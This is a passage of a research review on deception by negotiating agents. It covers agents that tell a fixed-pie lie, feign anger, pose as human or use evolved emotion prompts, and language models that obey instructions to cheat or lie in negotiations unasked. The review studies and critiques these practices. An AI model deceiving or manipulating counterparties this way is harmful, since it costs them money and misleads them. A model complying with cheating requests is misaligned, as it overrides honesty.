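LyingAgent, Nazari's agent that told the fixed-pie lie in a friendly manner, scored highest, averaging 9.6 points more than Pinocchio. Cena came second, 6.9 points ahead of Pinocchio, and the gap between the top two was not significant. Pinocchio, however, was the best liked. Wotan came closest in likeability, 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale, followed by Elphaba at 1.5 points lower.

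People liked Cena less the more messages it sent and the larger the share it took. LyingAgent's likeability did not fall as its share rose, even though its deals were often closer to 70/30 than to an even split. Unlike Cena's anger, LyingAgent's misrepresentation hid the unfairness. Not all of Cena's success can be credited to anger, though, because Cena also made very tough offers.

The league tested only single negotiations, in which an agent has little to lose by being disliked. Van Kleef and De Dreu had found that people kept conceding to someone who had been angry in an earlier negotiation. But their participants had to negotiate with that person again, whereas a customer might go elsewhere.

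### Reading honesty from behaviour

People might resist these tactics if they could tell an honest partner from a dishonest one. For *Trust Me* (2016), Lucas, Stratou and colleagues recorded pairs of people in a multi-issue bargaining task and used software to track their facial expressions, gestures, gaze and conversation. They then built models to predict who was honest and who seemed honest to their partner. The signals that predicted actual honesty differed from those that predicted apparent honesty, so people were poor judges of it. They relied too much on the face, while models that combined several kinds of behaviour did better.

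According to the World Economic Forum's *Think you're good at deciding who's trustworthy?* (2017), participants took contempt as a sign of dishonesty, which it wasn't, and trusted people who moved their heads a lot, although this was associated with dishonesty. They read only one cue correctly, judging people who talked more to be less trustworthy.

These findings concern people, and the cues might not carry over to an artificial face. But the designer of a virtual human chooses how much it talks and moves its head. If people trust certain movements for bad reasons, a designer could give those movements to a dishonest agent.

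### When anger backfires

Displayed anger can also make the other side less willing to settle. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) studied negotiations over things that some participants considered morally significant. Those participants conceded less when they saw an angry face and more when they saw a sad one. People who think they are defending a principle may take anger as an attack on it, while sadness lets them give way without feeling bullied.

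ICT's KODIS corpus contains thousands of role-played dialogues, from many cultures, in which a buyer accuses an online seller of sending the wrong item. The two have posted negative reviews of each other, and they argue about a refund, the removal of the reviews and an apology. *Are AI Negotiators Effective?* (Hale, 2025) describes disputes that spiral, with each side answering anger with anger until they walk away with the relationship damaged.

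The phone sellers in the 2011 experiment argued about future terms, and they mostly took the agent's anger to be about their offers. The KODIS buyers and sellers accuse each other of past wrongs, so anger can feel personal. This probably explains much of the difference, though nobody has compared the two settings directly. Hale hopes that artificial mediators trained on the corpus could stop such spirals early, but he also asks how to prevent AI negotiators from manipulating people. He would rather have AI assist human negotiators than replace them.

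### Emotions selected for profit

In the ICT experiments, a person decided when the agent would look angry. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, instead used an automatic search to find which emotions got the best results. They studied language models haggling over goods such as electronics, furniture and vehicles. Before each of the buyer's messages, the program picks one of seven emotions and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the prompt. A table gives the probability of each emotion following another, so the buyer might tend to move from anger to sadness.

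The search starts with a population of random emotional sequences and tests them in simulated negotiations. Successful policies are more likely to survive, and the program combines parts of them and makes random changes to produce the next generation. If the two sides reach a deal, the policy's score is

R = α · b / (1 + log e),

where b is the buyer's savings on a scale from 0 to 1, e is the number of rounds, and α is a constant. A failed negotiation scores zero. The formula strongly favours quick deals: with natural logarithms, a deal that takes seven rounds scores only about a third as much as the same deal in one round. Nothing in it rewards an emotion for being an accurate guide to the buyer's limits.

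Long and colleagues tested the method in 20 scenarios, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model as both buyers and sellers. The sellers received no emotional instructions. Buyers with evolved emotions reached agreement more often, saved more and finished faster than buyers with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion.

The experiment tested the evolved policies against language models, so it does not show that they would work on people. Long and colleagues argue that the policies work on models because training on human writing has linked emotional words to particular bargaining stances. If so, something roughly like reverse appraisal may occur in models that have learned about anger only from text.

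### Is a false scowl better than a false statement?

Some people consider it more acceptable to mislead through emotion than through words, a view Gratch draws from the negotiation researchers Fulmer, Barry and Long. The view has some merit, since a person who scowls makes no claim or promise. People often control their expressions to be polite or professional, and few customers expect a shop assistant's smile to be sincere. A negotiator misled this way also still knows what the deal is worth to them and can refuse it.

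Defenders of a program that displays emotions can add that people may give those emotions little weight when they know a program is displaying them, as they did in the 2013 negotiation. A program's expression can also be honest without any feeling behind it. If an agent frowns only when an offer is below what its principal would accept, the frown gives the other side accurate and useful information.

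But the experiments on inferred limits weaken the case for leniency. People concede to anger largely because they treat it as evidence of how far the other side will go. When the bicycle seller scowls at $400, the buyer ends up with the same false belief, and loses the same $50, as if the seller had lied about the lowest acceptable price, so it seems strange to condemn only the lie. The scowl may be harder to deal with because the buyer cannot quote it back or check it. The buyer's best defence is probably to ask for the seller's lowest price, so that the seller has to answer honestly, refuse or lie outright.

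Faking anger is also easier for a program than for a person, who has to keep up the act and may slip or really lose their temper. A program can repeat the same expression with thousands of customers and adjust it until it works. This is a reason to hold programs to a stricter standard than people.

A sensible standard is whether the emotion an agent displays matches its actual position. The angry agent of 2011 fails because it showed anger whatever the participant offered. Grumpy does somewhat better because it showed anger only at poor offers or hostile messages. But its anger did not mean that its limits were any tougher, since Pinocchio judged offers by the same rules and looked sad instead.

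Pretending to be human is worse because it adds a plain lie to the emotional display, and in the 2013 experiment it made anger far more effective. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards, but a company would have little reason to. Agents should at least disclose that they are programs, although Brad's success suggests that disclosure alone will not protect people.

It also matters whose interests the display serves. In *Effects of Perceived Agency and Message Tone*, Lucas, Krämer and colleagues (2018) studied the tone of messages from virtual personal trainers. A trainer that acts disappointed by a missed workout is trying to get its user to do something the user presumably wants to do. It can be less clear whose interests friendliness serves. In *Listen to My Body*, Artstein, Traum and colleagues compared persuasion by a robot and a virtual human, with and without conversation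 meant to build familiarity. If a salesperson's program used such conversation to make customers less careful, they could fairly complain even if every word of it were true.

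## When people tell an agent to deceive for them

ICT's researchers decided when Hassan, LyingAgent and Grumpy would lie or scowl. An agent working for a customer could instead take orders from that customer, its principal, who may want it to lie.

People have long used human representatives for unpleasant work. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, cite research finding that drug companies prefer to raise prices steeply through an intermediary, and that their customers are less angry when they do. In the paper's own experiments, however, people seemed to become fairer when they acted through a computer agent.

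### Fairness through an agent

Most of these experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 20 lottery tickets and both get nothing if the other refuses. Participants also played a variant in which the proposer keeps their own share even if the other refuses. Some participants made each decision on the spot, while others programmed an agent beforehand, for instance by marking which possible offers it should accept. The final experiment was a negotiation over mobile phones with a buyer who conceded very little. The opponents in all the experiments were really scripts.

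| Situation | Measure | Acting directly | Programming an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a split of 20 tickets | Average offer | 6.4 tickets | 7.2 tickets |
| Receiving an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | Acceptance rate | 62% | 39% |
| Selling phones to a stubborn buyer | Deals reached | 44% | 23% |
| Selling phones to a stubborn buyer | Average concession | 266 points | 80 points |

*All differences were statistically significant.*

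The cause seems to be planning ahead. In another experiment, some people wrote down their decisions in advance, without an agent. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed an agent and 60% for people who decided on the spot. De Melo and colleagues suggest that someone who must decide how to respond to every possible offer takes a broader view and relies more on social norms.

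But "fairness" here is broad enough to include turning down a bad offer and holding out against a greedy buyer. Only the first row of the table shows any generosity, and it is less than one ticket in 20. Participants also had no opportunity to lie. A principal who wants an even split could still be happy for an agent to invent a rival bid to get it.

### A questionnaire about tactics

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked about deception directly in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. Their Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory (ANTI) lists 17 tactics, which people rate from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The ratings measure endorsement, a person's stated willingness to authorize a tactic, and could also serve as instructions to an agent.

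| Type of tactic | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far above what you hope to get | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating how good your alternatives are | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| Withholding | Hiding your real bottom line | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Negative emotion | Expressing anger to extract concessions | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |
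| Positive emotion | Expressing sympathy with the opponent's plight | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |

*Average endorsement on the seven-point scale. The Study 3 figures come from before the negotiation.*

The researchers combine misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into one deception score. Withholding raises this score considerably because people mostly accept it. Without withholding, the average in Study 1 would have dropped from 4.0 to about 3.5, on the unwilling side of the scale's midpoint.

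The score also omits some tactics that could mislead. In one positive-emotion item, the agent gives the impression that it cares about the opponent's personal welfare. In a tough-bargaining item, it conveys that the person it represents is in no hurry, which may be false.

### Novices, veterans and bad experiences

In Study 1, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house. Those who expected to program an agent had an average deception score of 4.17, against 3.86 for those who expected to negotiate themselves. The difference was significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

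Using an agent affected how much deception people endorsed mainly among those with little experience. Veterans endorsed more deception than novices among people who would negotiate for themselves, but experience made no significant difference among those who would use an agent.

Lucas offers two possible reasons in Blumenthal (2020), *When Bots Do the Negotiating, Humans More Likely to Engage in Deceptive Techniques*, an article for the university. Novices may doubt that they can use such tactics well, or they may feel uncomfortable using them. The study does not show whether agents remove a practical obstacle to lying (lack of skill) or weaken a moral one (discomfort).

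Study 2 repeated the comparison with 173 people. The gap was similar (4.00 against 3.74) but not significant in this smaller sample. People with more experience reported better experiences, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that experienced negotiators endorse more deception because they have had more bad experiences. But when the researchers controlled for the amount of experience, people whose negotiations had been more unpleasant endorsed more deception. They may have learned to deceive from nasty opponents, or their own tactics may have made the negotiations unpleasant.

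### Ten minutes with a tough agent

In Study 3, 190 participants filled in ANTI to program an agent that would supposedly negotiate with other participants. They then spent ten minutes on IAGO negotiating with what they believed was someone else's agent, and filled in ANTI again.

Two of the possible opponents were fair: polite Pinocchio and rude Grumpy, who answered "Your offer sucks!" with "Well, so does your face!" Two new, tough agents, the polite Cheshire and the rude RedQueen, opened by demanding nearly everything and then conceded gradually. None of the four lied or withheld information. The tough agents averaged 36.6 points and the fair ones 32.0. Toughness had a reliable effect on endorsement, but rudeness did not.

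| Endorsement | Before tough agent | After | Before fair agent | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| Deception score | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

*The separate figures for misrepresentation and negative emotion come from* Welcome to the Real World*, the 2018 paper in which Mell and colleagues first reported this experiment.*

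The deception scores of the two groups changed in significantly different ways (p = .02, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the agents had no effect). The fall after a fair agent was significant on its own (p = .03), but the rise after a tough agent was not (p = .16). The better-supported finding is therefore that a fair agent made people less willing to deceive.

Mell and colleagues emphasize the rise instead. They write that people who met a tough negotiator were "much more willing" to have their agent lie, and that participants "became more vicious, not less". Blumenthal likewise lists a bad ten-minute negotiation among the conditions that make people willing to deceive. He mentions the effect of fair agents only later, among "other outcomes".

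The separate figures give this emphasis some support. After a tough agent, endorsement of misrepresentation and of negative emotion each rose by 0.4 points or more. The combined score hid part of this because participants as a whole became less keen on withholding, which fell from 5.19 to 4.91. (In their 2020 discussion, Mell and colleagues mistakenly include withholding among the tactics that rose.)

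Still, the researchers do not report whether those separate rises were significant, and the groups differed from the start. People about to meet a tough agent happened to score lower, so the two groups would probably have drawn closer on a second test anyway. That cannot fully explain the change, because the group that started lower ended higher. The groups were also unequal in size, with 110 people facing tough agents and 80 facing fair ones after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or ran out of time.

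Mell and colleagues compare the response to tit-for-tat, in which a player answers tough tactics with tough tactics. But participants were programming an agent to negotiate with *other* people, so any lies it told would have harmed someone who had done nothing to provoke them.

### Endorsing a lie and telling one

None of the three studies measured whether the agents that people programmed went on to lie. Approving a tactic on a questionnaire has no consequences, and what people approve of may not match what they would do.

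*Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality* (Jahan and Mell, 2024) compared people's opinions with their conduct, although the participants negotiated for themselves. The study was done at the University of Central Florida, where Mell had moved. After a negotiation on IAGO, 258 people answered questions about their personality, how truthful they had been, and whether success had required deception. Because of a technical fault, the software recorded actual lies for only 64 of them. In that group, people who called themselves truthful did lie less.

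People who were more open or more conscientious rated themselves as more truthful but also considered deception more necessary. Extraverts considered it much less necessary but rated themselves as slightly less truthful. People's opinions about deception therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether they will deceive. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which could explain part of this pattern. If the pattern is real, conscientious people who think lying is necessary might be especially tempted to have an agent lie for them, but nobody has tested this.

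Mell and colleagues have a different explanation for why their results conflict with de Melo's. They suggest that people can easily rationalize a general tactic, such as exaggerating their alternatives, whereas specifying a response to every possible offer makes them think about fairness.

### How assistants could weaken restraint

Gratch and Fast (2022) argue more broadly in *The power to harm* that AI assistants will lead people to behave less ethically. They first point out that assistants can interview job applicants, evaluate workers, set pay and negotiate deals, which increasingly gives people without staff or lawyers the power to act on others through an intermediary.

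Users can also personalize these assistants by telling them how to do a task as well as what to do, and in effect choose the ethical values they follow. ANTI is a simple example.

Acting through an intermediary weakens the checks that normally restrain people. In the research on human intermediaries that Gratch and Fast review, people who act through others can believe they are behaving ethically while showing less concern for those affected. They also receive less blame and expect less retaliation. Two other checks depend on people dealing with each other directly. According to Gratch (2023), in *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, people negotiating face to face usually feel guilty about taking advantage of their partner, and teammates call out each other's transgressions.

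*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person.

An assistant can give its user skill as well as cover. *The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators* (Gratch, 2021) describes how algorithms that model human psychology can detect novice negotiators' common mistakes and influence a negotiation's outcome. A tutor can use such algorithms to correct a student's fixed-pie bias, but a buyer's assistant could use them to exploit the same bias in a seller, even if the buyer has never heard of it.

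The argument is plausible, but the ANTI studies support only a modest version of it. A difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale fits Lucas's remark to Blumenthal that people's bidding "might get a little less ethical."

### Can designers prevent it?

The more hopeful view is that an agent's design can encourage good behaviour. De Melo and colleagues recommended letting users customize their agents because they expected this to make users fairer. Designers could also build agents that refuse to cheat, as a human representative can. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities in 13 experiments.

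In the early experiments, participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned more money the higher the numbers they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a program a rule for each number, about 75% were honest. When they chose example data to train the program, about half were. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The rest include people who moved the dial by a single notch, but honesty clearly fell from each method to the next.

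These results fit part of Mell and colleagues' explanation, because people who delegated were most honest when they had to specify every response. But even then they were less honest than people who reported for themselves, so customizing an agent does not reliably improve behaviour.

The dial also shows a problem with ANTI. A principal can reject every lie on the list and still authorize an agent to maximize gains at the opponent's expense, which counts as tough bargaining. Some language-model agents lie in negotiations without being asked, so this principal could benefit from lies it never approved.

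Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. In a later experiment, people reported earnings that were taxed, and the tax went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

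The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% of the time in the tax task. Human agents complied only about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Cheap machine agents could therefore increase cheating even if people's instructions stayed the same, by making delegation more common and replacing human agents who might have refused.

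The researchers tried several safeguards, placing each either in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. One warning was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. ChatGPT had written it from AI companies' own ethics statements, according to Scientific American. Another stated that misreporting the die roll is dishonest. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually became honest after any of the warnings, but the other three usually went on cheating in the die task. Only an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, made all four models mostly honest.

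Such a ban is hard to apply to negotiation because someone would have to anticipate each kind of lie. The company running the agent would also have to add the ban, since a user who wants the agent to lie has no reason to.

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so current models may refuse much more or less often.

Companies may also have little commercial reason to build agents that refuse. In another experiment, people who chose between agents based on their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine. However, 74% of participants in both the language-instruction and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues recommend that people always have that option, and that designers avoid controls that let users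 claim ignorance of what the machine will do.

### Where to draw the line

Delegating a lie does not make it less harmful. If a buyer's agent invents a rival bid, the seller loses as much as if the buyer had invented it, and a buyer who authorized the lie is just as responsible for it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the buyer asked only for the best price. The developer deserves a larger share of the blame if they had seen similar agents lie, because they should have expected a lie and the buyer may not have. Consumer agents now make purchases for their users, who may never see what the agent told the seller.

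An agent that refused everything in ANTI's deception score would be a poor representative, because it could not keep its principal's bottom line secret. It makes more sense to allow withholding, such as declining to reveal the bottom line, and forbid misrepresentation, such as stating a false one. Participants' ratings roughly match this distinction, with withholding above 5 in every study and misrepresentation below 4.

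People with honest agents may object that they will lose out to people whose agents lie. The success of the fixed-pie lie suggests that this concern is justified, which is a good reason for a marketplace to impose the same rule on every agent instead of leaving honesty to each user. In Study 3, people who had just dealt with a fair agent wanted less deception from their own, which is also somewhat encouraging.
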